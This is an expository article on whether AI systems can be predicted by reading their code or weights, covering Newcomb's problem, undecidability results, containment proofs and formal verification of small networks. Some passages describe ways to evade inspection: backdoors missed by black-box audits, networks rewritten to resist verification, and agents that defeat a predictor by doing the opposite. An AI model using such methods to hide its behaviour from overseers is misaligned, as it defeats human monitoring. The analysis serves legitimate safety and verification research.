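# Predicting what an AI will do by inspecting its code or weights

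## What it means to predict an agent by inspecting it

Many arguments in decision theory and game theory concern an agent whose choice somebody else has already predicted. When the agent is a computer program, the usual explanation is that the predictor has read its source code. The counterpart for a neural network would be reading its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. Whether anyone can predict an AI system this way is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

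### Newcomb's problem

The best known of these arguments is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor forecasts the choice and puts the million in the opaque box only if it predicts one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

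| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick left the predictor's method open. In Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), he suggested a graduate student from another planet who first measures the state of our brains. Writers on AI have been more specific. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who blackmails a stock-trading AI. It assumes "for simplicity" that the researcher can predict the AI perfectly once they have its source code. In *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the player submits a program and a human programmer reads it to predict its choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) lets the predictor use a mental model,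 notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. These methods are stipulated, and the arguments that use them require no more than that.

The predictor doesn't have to be very good. Suppose it is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence about the forecast, and so values the two options like this:

- One box: p × 1,000,000
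- Both boxes: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000, which simplifies to 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × p exceeds 1,001,000, or when p is above 0.5005. At 90% accuracy, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. Readers had sent Gardner the 0.5005 threshold by 1974. Nozick had presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. But the statistician Radford Neal, in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), expects that many people would still take one, and notes that the evidential argument applies just as well at 51%.

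The phrase "whichever choice the agent makes" matters because a predictor can have high overall accuracy without examining anyone. If 95% of people take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts "both" is right 95% of the time, but one-boxers never find the million. Let a be the share of one-boxers that a predictor forecasts correctly, and b the share of two-boxers. The same arithmetic favours one-boxing only when a + b is above 1.001, and for the predictor that always forecasts "both", a + b is 1. Neal therefore sets the condition on the accuracy for each choice, not on the overall success rate.

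A causal decision theorist takes both boxes whatever the value of p. Causal decision theory rates an act by its effects, and taking a box cannot affect what the predictor did yesterday. If the million is there with probability q, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, for every q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports the view that this reasoning holds even if the prediction is certain to be accurate. Nozick offered a parallel in which a man may have inherited a gene that causes both an early death and a taste for scholarship. If he gives up graduate school to make himself less likely to carry the gene, his reasoning is "perfectly wild", because the choice is evidence about the gene but has no influence on it.

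Accuracy does matter to the causal theorist before the forecast is made, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box at that point, because the disposition would then cause the forecast. A programmer whose code the predictor will later read is in the same position. For the programmer, the sum with p in it is a causal calculation, with the same break-even point of 0.5005. This is probably the version that matters most for AI, since an AI system is built before anyone inspects it.

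### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The other standard setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
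| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell gives the player's own payoff first. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet both players prefer 3 each to 1 each.

Now suppose one player predicts the other and copies the predicted move. By the evidential calculation, cooperating against a predictor of accuracy p is worth 3p, and defecting is worth p + 5 × (1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better only when p is above 5/7, about 71%. The accuracy required of inspection therefore depends on the payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor only slightly better than chance is enough because the prize is a thousand times the guaranteed amount. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and predict it with 90% accuracy. With the payoffs above, cooperating would be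 worth 2.7 to the agent and defecting 1.4. In the theory of program equilibrium, both players submit programs that can read each other.

### Reading an agent, running it and watching it

Someone who has an agent's source code can predict its behaviour by inspection or by simulation. Inspection means examining the agent's code, weights or internal states, while simulation means running the agent, or a copy of it, on the input in question. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) treats known source code as one thing that makes accurate simulation possible, and contrasts this with games in which programs receive each other's source text and must draw their own inferences from it. Much of what decision theorists attribute to reading an agent's code requires only having the code, because it can be run without being read.

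Neal points out that someone could perfectly predict an AI running on an ordinary digital computer by running a copy of it in the same artificial environment on a faster machine. Nobody can do this to a person, and quantum physics forbids an exact copy of a person even in principle. For the prediction to work, the AI's copy must receive exactly the same input as the original. A live video feed from outside would spoil the prediction, as would any random event that the copy doesn't share. The simulation also takes about as much computing as the original run.

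Simulation can change what the agent ought to do. An agent that knows about the simulated copy can't tell whether it is the copy, and if it is, its choice decides what goes into the original's box. Neal assumes that the two possibilities are equally likely and that the copy wants the original to do well. One-boxing then gains $1,000,000 in one case and loses $1,000 in the other, an average gain of $499,500, so even causal decision theory recommends taking one box. This argument doesn't apply when the predictor reads the code without running it, because that creates no copy.

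Black-box testing is an easier alternative to both. The auditor chooses some inputs, observes the outputs, and extrapolates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much access, partly because the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That seems too strong, because the guarantee covers only the inputs the auditor tried, and only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) observes that such tests are unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers for unusual behaviour), and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

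### What there is to read

Auditors sort access into "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box", but they define these terms differently, so it is safer to name the specific things an auditor can access. For Casper and colleagues, white-box access means access to weights, activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on one particular input) and gradients, and the ability to train the model further. They class source code as "outside-the-box" information, along with documentation and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts source code as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to prompts, logs and records of tool use with no view of the model's internals, whereas Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of those internals.

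The source code of a hand-written program fully specifies its behavior, but a neural network's code specifies very little without the weights. For example, a player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma might run only the code "cooperate if w × m + b is above zero", where m is 1 if the other player cooperated last time and 0 if not. The same code produces different strategies depending on the weights w and b. With w = 1 and b = −0.5, the player copies the other's last move. With w = 0 and b = −1, it always defects. With w = −1 and b = 0.5, it does the opposite of the other player's last move.

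A large language model has the same structure, but with billions of numbers instead of two. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes its software as a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and notes that researchers still fail to predict many of its behaviours from the architecture, training data and training objective. The weights hold nearly everything that distinguishes one such model from another, but unlike w and b, they come with no indication of what each one is for.

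The weights alone don't determine what a deployed model does. Kovarik and colleagues suggest viewing a language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling parameters, among other things. Changing one line of the prompt can reverse a model's choice without changing any weights, and a model that searches the web acts on text that no inspector has seen. Random sampling also limits how accurate a prediction can be. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks among them at random. If it cooperates in 80% of runs on some input, even a predictor who understands it completely can be right about a single run at most 80% of the time, unless the predictor also knows the random numbers.

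Few outsiders get to inspect the code or weights of the leading closed models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reported in January 2026 that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to them.

### Targets and scores

A predictor may want to know what an agent will choose on one known input. If the agent is a program, simulating it usually gives the answer. The predictor may instead want to know the agent's whole policy, meaning what it does on every input. Nobody can list that for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows roughly 10^470 prompts of a hundred tokens. A third possibility is to predict a property of the policy, such as "never defects", which is much less detailed than the full policy but still covers every input. Testing can refute such a property by finding one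 defection, but no number of tests can prove it. If an agent defects on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of catching it. Inspection could in principle do better by finding the reason the agent never defects, although Rice's theorem rules out a single method that settles such questions for all programs.

With neural networks, inspection often means using a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from the network's activations. Researchers run the network on many labelled inputs, record the activations at one layer, fit the classifier to some of the examples and test it on the rest. Activations exist only while the network runs, so a probe needs the input and part of the computation, much as simulation does. Its output counts as a prediction when it gives the answer before the network does. A successful probe shows that the activations contain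 the information, but not that the network uses it.

An accuracy score is informative only when compared with the base rate, which is the accuracy a predictor reaches by always naming the most common outcome. If an agent cooperates in 90% of games, a probe with 91% accuracy beats the base rate by only one percentage point, so it has learned almost nothing. The lazy predictor in Newcomb's problem fails for the same reason.

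Researchers often report AUC instead, which is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe for defection scores two defections at 0.9 and 0.4, and three cooperations at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The defection has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A probe that always predicts the same outcome gets only 0.5, however common that outcome is. But a detector with a high AUC can raise many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of 10,000 cases are defections, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will raise 1,070 alarms, of which 990 are false.

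How useful an inspection is depends on what the inspector predicted, how accurately, with what resources, and how much the inspection improved on black-box testing. The resources include computing, access to the agent's code or weights, and any training that the inspector's tools need before they work. Published results most easily leave out the comparison with black-box testing, because it requires a second predictor to attempt the same task using only the agent's outputs.

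## A universal checker for harmful programs

The most ambitious program inspection tool would be a single procedure that determines whether any program will do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that nobody can write one. Their hypothetical checker, Harm(R, D), takes a program R and its input data D, which for an AI system might be the state of the world. It always finishes, returning TRUE if the run would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. The researchers assume that everyone agrees on what counts as harm, so the obstacle is purely computational.

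### The halting problem and HaltHarm

The proof rests on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program T, given an input I, eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm does this correctly for every T and I. Suppose one did, and call it Halt. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. G loops forever if Halt returns yes and stops if Halt returns no. So when G is given its own text, it loops forever if Halt returns that G stops, and it stops if Halt returns that G runs forever. Halt is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

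Alfonseca and colleagues carry this over to harm with a two-line program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() stands for any routine that is certain to harm people and finishes in finite time. T runs isolated from the outside world, so it can't harm anyone by itself. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Suppose that Harm gives the right answer for every program and all data.
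2. Take any T and I, and compute Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)).
3. HaltHarm reaches its second line only if T stops on I, so the result is TRUE exactly when T stops on I.
4. Harm therefore solves the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no such checker.

The paper describes Harm as simulating R in isolation, but the proof applies to any method, whether it reads the code, runs it, or combines the two.

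A checker can still confirm that a harmful program is harmful, however. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must keep out programs that ever "open the safe". If a program is going to open the safe, the gatekeeper can confirm it by running the program in isolation and waiting. But no procedure can confirm every program that never will. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unproven either way when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A test run reached 2,000,004 without opening the safe. The program is short and legible, so a gatekeeper could understand every line and still not know whether it is safe.

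### Rice's theorem

Harm is one of many properties for which no universal checker can exist. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property depends only on what a program does, so two programs that behave identically either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. One example is "defects on at least one input". "Has fewer than 100 lines" isn't semantic because it depends on the program's text, and a checker can decide it by counting lines.

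The proof uses the same construction as HaltHarm. Let P be a semantic property, and suppose that a program that silently runs forever lacks it. (If the silent program has P, we can use "lacks P" instead, since a checker for one is a checker for the other.) Let Q be a program that has P. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that silently runs T on I and then behaves like Q. If T stops, the new program has P. If T never stops, the new program silently runs forever and lacks P. A checker for P would therefore solve the halting problem. HaltHarm is the case where P is "harms humans" and Q is HarmHumans().

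Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem as if it covered every non-trivial property of a program, which is too broad. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that the theorem doesn't apply to properties that depend on how a machine computes its answer, such as how long it takes. Fox suspects that containment is such a property. One machine might write a secret into its memory, where a snooper could read it, and then erase it, while another machine with identical outputs never writes the secret. Fox concludes that the undecidability of containment doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

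That is a fair correction to the appeal to Rice's theorem, but it doesn't affect the HaltHarm proof, which relies directly on the halting problem. As Fox acknowledges, a property can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable. For example, "harms humans and has an even number of lines" depends partly on the program's text, but a checker for it would still solve the halting problem, since anyone can add a blank line to HaltHarm if its line count is odd.

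### Can one agent learn another's decision theory?

The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* applies the theorem to arguments like Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI blackmails people who can foresee it. In such arguments, agent A often studies agent B's source code and learns that B has some property. According to the post, no A can do this reliably for arbitrary B, so A can't find out which decision theory B uses and can't blackmail it, even if A and B are clones.

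Anyone who reads a program whose entire text is "take one box" knows what it will do in Newcomb's problem. Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, and the replies to the post illustrate this with a program that consists of "return 0". They also mention Coq and Idris, programming languages in which a type checker can guarantee that a program halts. Whether one program will do something on one input is always decidable in the technical sense, because either "yes" or "no" is correct and a one-line algorithm prints the correct answer. People may not know which algorithm that is, as with Goldbach's conjecture.

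The clone example fails for a simpler reason. Whether two arbitrary programs behave identically is undecidable, but two programs with the same text and the same input will do the same thing (random numbers aside). An agent can know this without analyzing its own code.

The phrase "which decision theory B uses" is also a mistake, because it doesn't clearly describe a semantic property. Two programs could make the same choices in every situation by different reasoning. A blackmailer only needs to know whether B would pay, which is a semantic property and can often be determined by reading the code if B is a simple program.

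The argument does work against a predictor that must predict every program it receives. The program's author could make the choice of boxes depend on a long search whose result nobody can foresee. In Newcomb's problem this would be a poor strategy, because the predictor can leave the box empty if it can't read the program. An author who wants the million therefore has a reason to write a program the predictor can read.

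### Arbitrary programs and universal machines

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes the same distinction between arbitrary and particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers predict some of the consequences of particular programs every day.

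Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this. They assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, a program that can run any other program given to it as data. Even for a single, known universal program R, no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible D whether R does harm when run on data D.

CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, and that very capable systems have no obvious need to. The forum post *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* replies that builders who want to guarantee safety would then have to show that their system never uses arbitrary programs. Builders who offer a guarantee do have to prove it, but this condition is too strict. A service that runs any code it receives in a sealed environment, stops it after one second and prints the result still can't open the safe. To check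 this, the inspector needs to understand the seal and the timer, but not the code inside.

### Checkers that answer "don't know"

The universal checker, Harm, must give a verdict on every program, but a checker that may abstain is possible, and some are in daily use. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier admits only extension programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. With proof-carrying code, the supplier attaches a proof of safety to the program, and the recipient only has to check the proof.

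How much a checker loses by abstaining depends on the programs. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker of n bits that never wrongly certifies must fail to certify some safe program of about n bits. That program searches for its own certificate and opens the safe if it finds one. An error-free checker can never certify it, because the certificate would make it open the safe, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. On ordinary programs the loss can be small. In Pérez-Acle's test of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, the abstaining methods certified 98.2% as safe without an error.

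Running a program for a limited number of steps also worked well on random code. Among 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a 64-step test missed just two in the whole sample, and a 128-step test missed none. Random code is a poor model of designed or trained software, but the experiment suggests that most hard cases are deliberately constructed.

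Alfonseca and colleagues concede that in practice a checker's error rate could at best be "arbitrarily small, yet positive". That would be low enough for Newcomb's problem, where a predictor needs an accuracy of only 50.05%, but such accuracy is possible only as an average over the programs that the predictor is actually given. A checker that flips coins can't be right with probability two-thirds on every program. If it could, an ordinary algorithm could work through all the coin flips, take the majority verdict and always be right, which is impossible. Someone who knows how the predictor works can therefore write a program on which it fails.

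### Programs built to be checked

Builders can assemble a system from parts with proven properties instead of analysing an arbitrary one. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a finite set of basic models that have the desired property and operations that preserve it. Every system built from this set also has the property, so none needs a separate check. The systems that can be built this way form an infinite, enumerable set, which means a computer could list them.

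The most practical example from Melo and colleagues is a filter. A judge function checks the input and the model's proposed output, and if it rejects the output, the filter substitutes a harmless one that the judge accepts. Provided that the model and the judge always halt, the combined system never produces an output that the judge rejects. An inspector can establish this by reading the filter, without understanding the model inside. The filter requires extra computation and makes the system somewhat less useful. It also needs a judge that recognises bad outputs, and Melo and colleagues regard writing one as the main difficulty. The guarantee doesn't cover which of the permitted outputs the model will produce. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a filter that blocks defection makes the player completely predictable, but only because cooperation is the one move left.

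### Time limits

The problem becomes decidable if a program can run only for a limited time. To find out whether it opens the safe within T steps, an inspector can run it in isolation for T steps. Reading the code is often faster, but Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that never abstains or errs must take roughly T steps on at least some programs, which is no faster than simulating them.

The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the full budget was right every time. The other seven included one that simulated half the budget, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, and one that flipped a coin. Each of the seven was wrong at every budget about the program built against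 it.

Safety is also decidable when a machine has finite memory, but the check can take too long to be practical. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, and a checker may have to follow the machine through a large share of them.

### What this means for language models

A language model computes the probabilities for one next token in a forward pass, which takes a fixed number of arithmetic operations and so always halts. To write a longer text, the software runs the model repeatedly until the model produces an end marker. The model may never produce one, so the software also stops after a set number of tokens. In an earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues warn that an agent can lose this guarantee of halting. If an outer loop keeps calling the model and feeding its outputs back to it, each call halts but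 the whole process may not.

Rice's theorem can apply to AI systems with unbounded scratch space. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) cites proofs that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can carry out any computation under certain idealised conditions. Under those conditions the theorem applies to them, and it also applies to an idealised agent that can run code and has unlimited files and time. Someone could tell such an agent to run a script and delete a database when the script finishes. Predicting whether an obedient agent will delete the database means predicting whether the script halts, which no program can do for every script.

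Deployed models don't meet these conditions, as Agarwal notes, because they have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. If such a model has no outside memory and always picks the most probable token, it can be in only finitely many states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself, and every question about its behaviour is decidable. But nobody could check every prompt. A billion computers, each running a billion prompts a second for the age of the universe, would test fewer than 10^36 of the 10^500 hundred-token prompts that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows. Some methods avoid testing prompts one by one, but verification is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

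These limits apply to claims about all prompts. Simulation can still predict the response to a single known one.

### The wider claims of 2026

Several papers from 2026 draw much broader conclusions. Agarwal, for example, argues that no procedure for verifying alignment can be at once sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned one) and tractable (it finishes in time polynomial in the system's size). One supporting theorem combines Rice's theorem with the hardness of verifying networks. According to the other, a tractable verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system may give the same outputs on all of them.

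Agarwal illustrates the second theorem with a system that has one parameter, θ. The system takes a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the number is above θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier whose tests all miss that gap can't tell them apart. The theorem limits black-box testing, but an inspector could tell which system is aligned by reading θ and comparing it with 0.05. Nobody can do this for a model with billions of parameters, because the computation is too difficult.

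In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) rejects the answer of Melo and colleagues. The paper accepts that the safety of any fixed, finite system is decidable, but argues that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems, and that a system that rewrites itself may become any of them. It then proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether safety will survive the next rewrite, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification.

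That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that each rewrite adds 2 to the number a program outputs, and that the only forbidden output is 5. A program that outputs 3 is safe now but unsafe after one rewrite. A program that outputs 0 will then output 2, 4, 6 and so on. It never stops changing, but it is provably safe forever because its outputs are always even. As with HaltHarm, the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones. A developer could require a proof of safety before each rewrite and refuse any rewrite without one, though this would mean refusing some good rewrites.

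The same gap appears in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which argues from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system "will display undecidable and irreducible behavior". A Python interpreter can run any program, yet its behavior is perfectly predictable when the program prints "hello". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more careful. It accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions and denies only that solving them yields general guarantees, a denial the theorems support.

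### The agent that does the opposite

Turing's program G and the programs Pérez-Acle wrote against the eight checkers get the predictor's output and then do something else. Melo and colleagues compare this to an author who checks a librarian's catalogue, which lists whether each book will have a sequel, and then does the opposite. This strategy works only if the agent can get the prediction before it acts.

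In the ordinary Newcomb's problem the box is opaque, so the agent doesn't see the forecast. It could still try to work out the forecast by running the predictor's code, if it has the code and enough computing power. The outcome then depends on whether the agent or the predictor has more computing power. Pérez-Acle's full-budget checker was never wrong because the program ran out of steps before it could finish running the checker. Memory matters in a similar way, since a checker that is always right about programs using m bits of memory must itself use roughly m bits or more. An agent that has the predictor's code can therefore work out the forecast if it is larger than the predictor, but may be unable to if it is smaller. If two programs of equal power each try to simulate the other, neither may ever finish. Proof-based cooperation avoids this by having them reason about each other's code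 instead of running it.

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and an agent takes both if it sees the million but takes only the box meant for the million if that box is empty. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it puts the million in and the agent takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty and the agent takes only that one. Either forecast is wrong, however much computing power the predictor has, and even if it fully understands the agent's policy, which fits in one sentence. The predictor can instead forecast what the agent would do if it saw the million. The correct forecast is that the agent would take both boxes, and this remains correct even if the box turns out to be empty.

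The same thing can happen whenever somebody announces a forecast to the agent. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent might cooperate regardless, defect regardless, do what the forecast says, or do the reverse. Only an agent that does the reverse makes any announced forecast false. A predictor that can work out what this agent would do without an announcement can still be right by writing the forecast down and keeping it sealed. The agent also can't defeat the filter that Melo and colleagues propose in this way, because the filter waits for the output and doesn't need to predict it.

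## Proving what a small neural network will do

A neural network of fixed size always halts, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving what it will do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property on every input in a stated set. For a neural network, a program called a verifier does this by calculating with the weights. A successful proof is a prediction about all of those inputs, including ones nobody has tried.

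### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. That was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small neural networks that can replace the table and together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It computes a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights.

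Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a bad advisory somewhere between the tested inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a verifier of that name and used it to check ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
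| If the intruder is straight ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

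These properties have the same form as "never defects", since each covers every input in a region. The violation in the last row was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already found this discrepancy, so inspection only confirmed it. Another property failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, so the fault was in the property rather than the networks.

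The proofs also have a minor limitation, because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. It monitors the rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Bounds and cases

The hidden units in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise, so relu(z) = max(0, z). Consider a tiny network with one input and two ReLUs:

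f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

The cheapest way to bound the output is to push intervals through the network.

1. x is between 0 and 2, so relu(x) is too.
2. x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so relu(x − 1) is between 0 and 1.
3. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

This is correct but loose. Reaching −1 would require relu(x) to be 0, which happens only at x = 0, and relu(x − 1) to be 1, which happens only at x = 2. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units having the same input. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", but adds that they work well in practice.

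Splitting into cases gives the exact answer. The unit relu(x) needs no split, because x is never negative and the unit always passes it on. That leaves two cases for relu(x − 1):

- If x is at most 1, the unit outputs 0, so f(x) = x, which is between 0 and 1.
- If x is at least 1, the unit outputs x − 1, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The true range is 0 to 1. Within each case the network is a linear formula, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can quickly find the extremes of linear formulas. Reluplex ("ReLU with simplex") extends that algorithm. It looks for an input that violates the property, temporarily allows some ReLUs to have the wrong output, and repairs them one by one. It splits a unit into cases only after several repairs have failed. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists.

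Newer verifiers often avoid splitting by enclosing each ReLU between sloped lines. When z is between −1 and 1, relu(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least z. In the example z is x − 1, so relu(x − 1) is at most x/2 and at least x − 1. So f(x) is at least x − x/2, which is never negative, and at most x − (x − 1), which is 1. These lines give the exact range without any cases because they are written in terms of x. Worse lines would give a looser range. With 0 as the lower line, for example, the upper bound on f is 2. The verifier therefore searches for good slopes and splits only where the bounds are still too loose.

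### What NP-completeness implies

Each ReLU that the bounds leave undecided can double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex needed far fewer, because splitting about a tenth of the units into cases often settled all the rest.

They also proved that the general problem, deciding whether any input violates a given property, is NP-complete. It is in NP because a violation is easy to check: anyone can run the network on the violating input. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and computer scientists strongly believe that there isn't one. ("Fast" here means that the time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.)

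The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a puzzle called 3-SAT, each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. Let q1, q2 and q3 be 1 for conditions that hold and 0 for those that don't. Then 1 − relu(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. A network that adds up this expression for n clauses can output n only if all of them can hold at once. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

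The NP-completeness result is about the worst case over all networks, and doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Reluplex ran out of time on several of the ACAS Xu checks in 2017. Software and hardware have since improved, and in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three verifiers completed all 186 of these checks, with a limit of about two minutes per check.

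Two networks with identical behaviour can also differ in how hard they are to verify. When x isn't negative, the example above computes the same function as 1 − relu(1 − x), and interval bounds on this second version give the exact range, 0 to 1. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition came from Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it behaves the same but is harder to verify. A developer can therefore make a network easier or harder for others to predict. Under cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain behaviour that no efficient inspection will find.

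### Explaining a single decision

A verifier needs a property to check, but an inspector may only want to know what a decision depends on. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard it is to answer several such questions for models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Suppose the model plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and its inputs are facts about the other player.

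| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k facts reverse the choice? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts guarantee the choice, whatever the others are? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k facts that guarantees the choice? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Given some of the facts, in how many of the remaining cases does the model cooperate? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

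The decision diagrams here are a more general form of decision tree. A problem is in P if a fast method can solve it. A question is in coNP if a "no" answer is easy to check. Σ₂ᵖ questions ask whether some choice works in every possible case, and #P problems ask for a count. Computer scientists believe both are harder than NP.

Linear models are simpler to inspect than networks with hidden layers. Suppose a model cooperates if 5a + 2b + c is at least 4, and a, b and c are all 1. Then a guarantees cooperation by itself, because 5 is more than 4. Changing a to 0 reverses the choice, because 2 + 1 is less than 4. An inspector can find both the input that guarantees the choice and the change that reverses it by looking for the largest weights. This shortcut isn't available in a network with hidden layers, because the effect of one input depends on the others.

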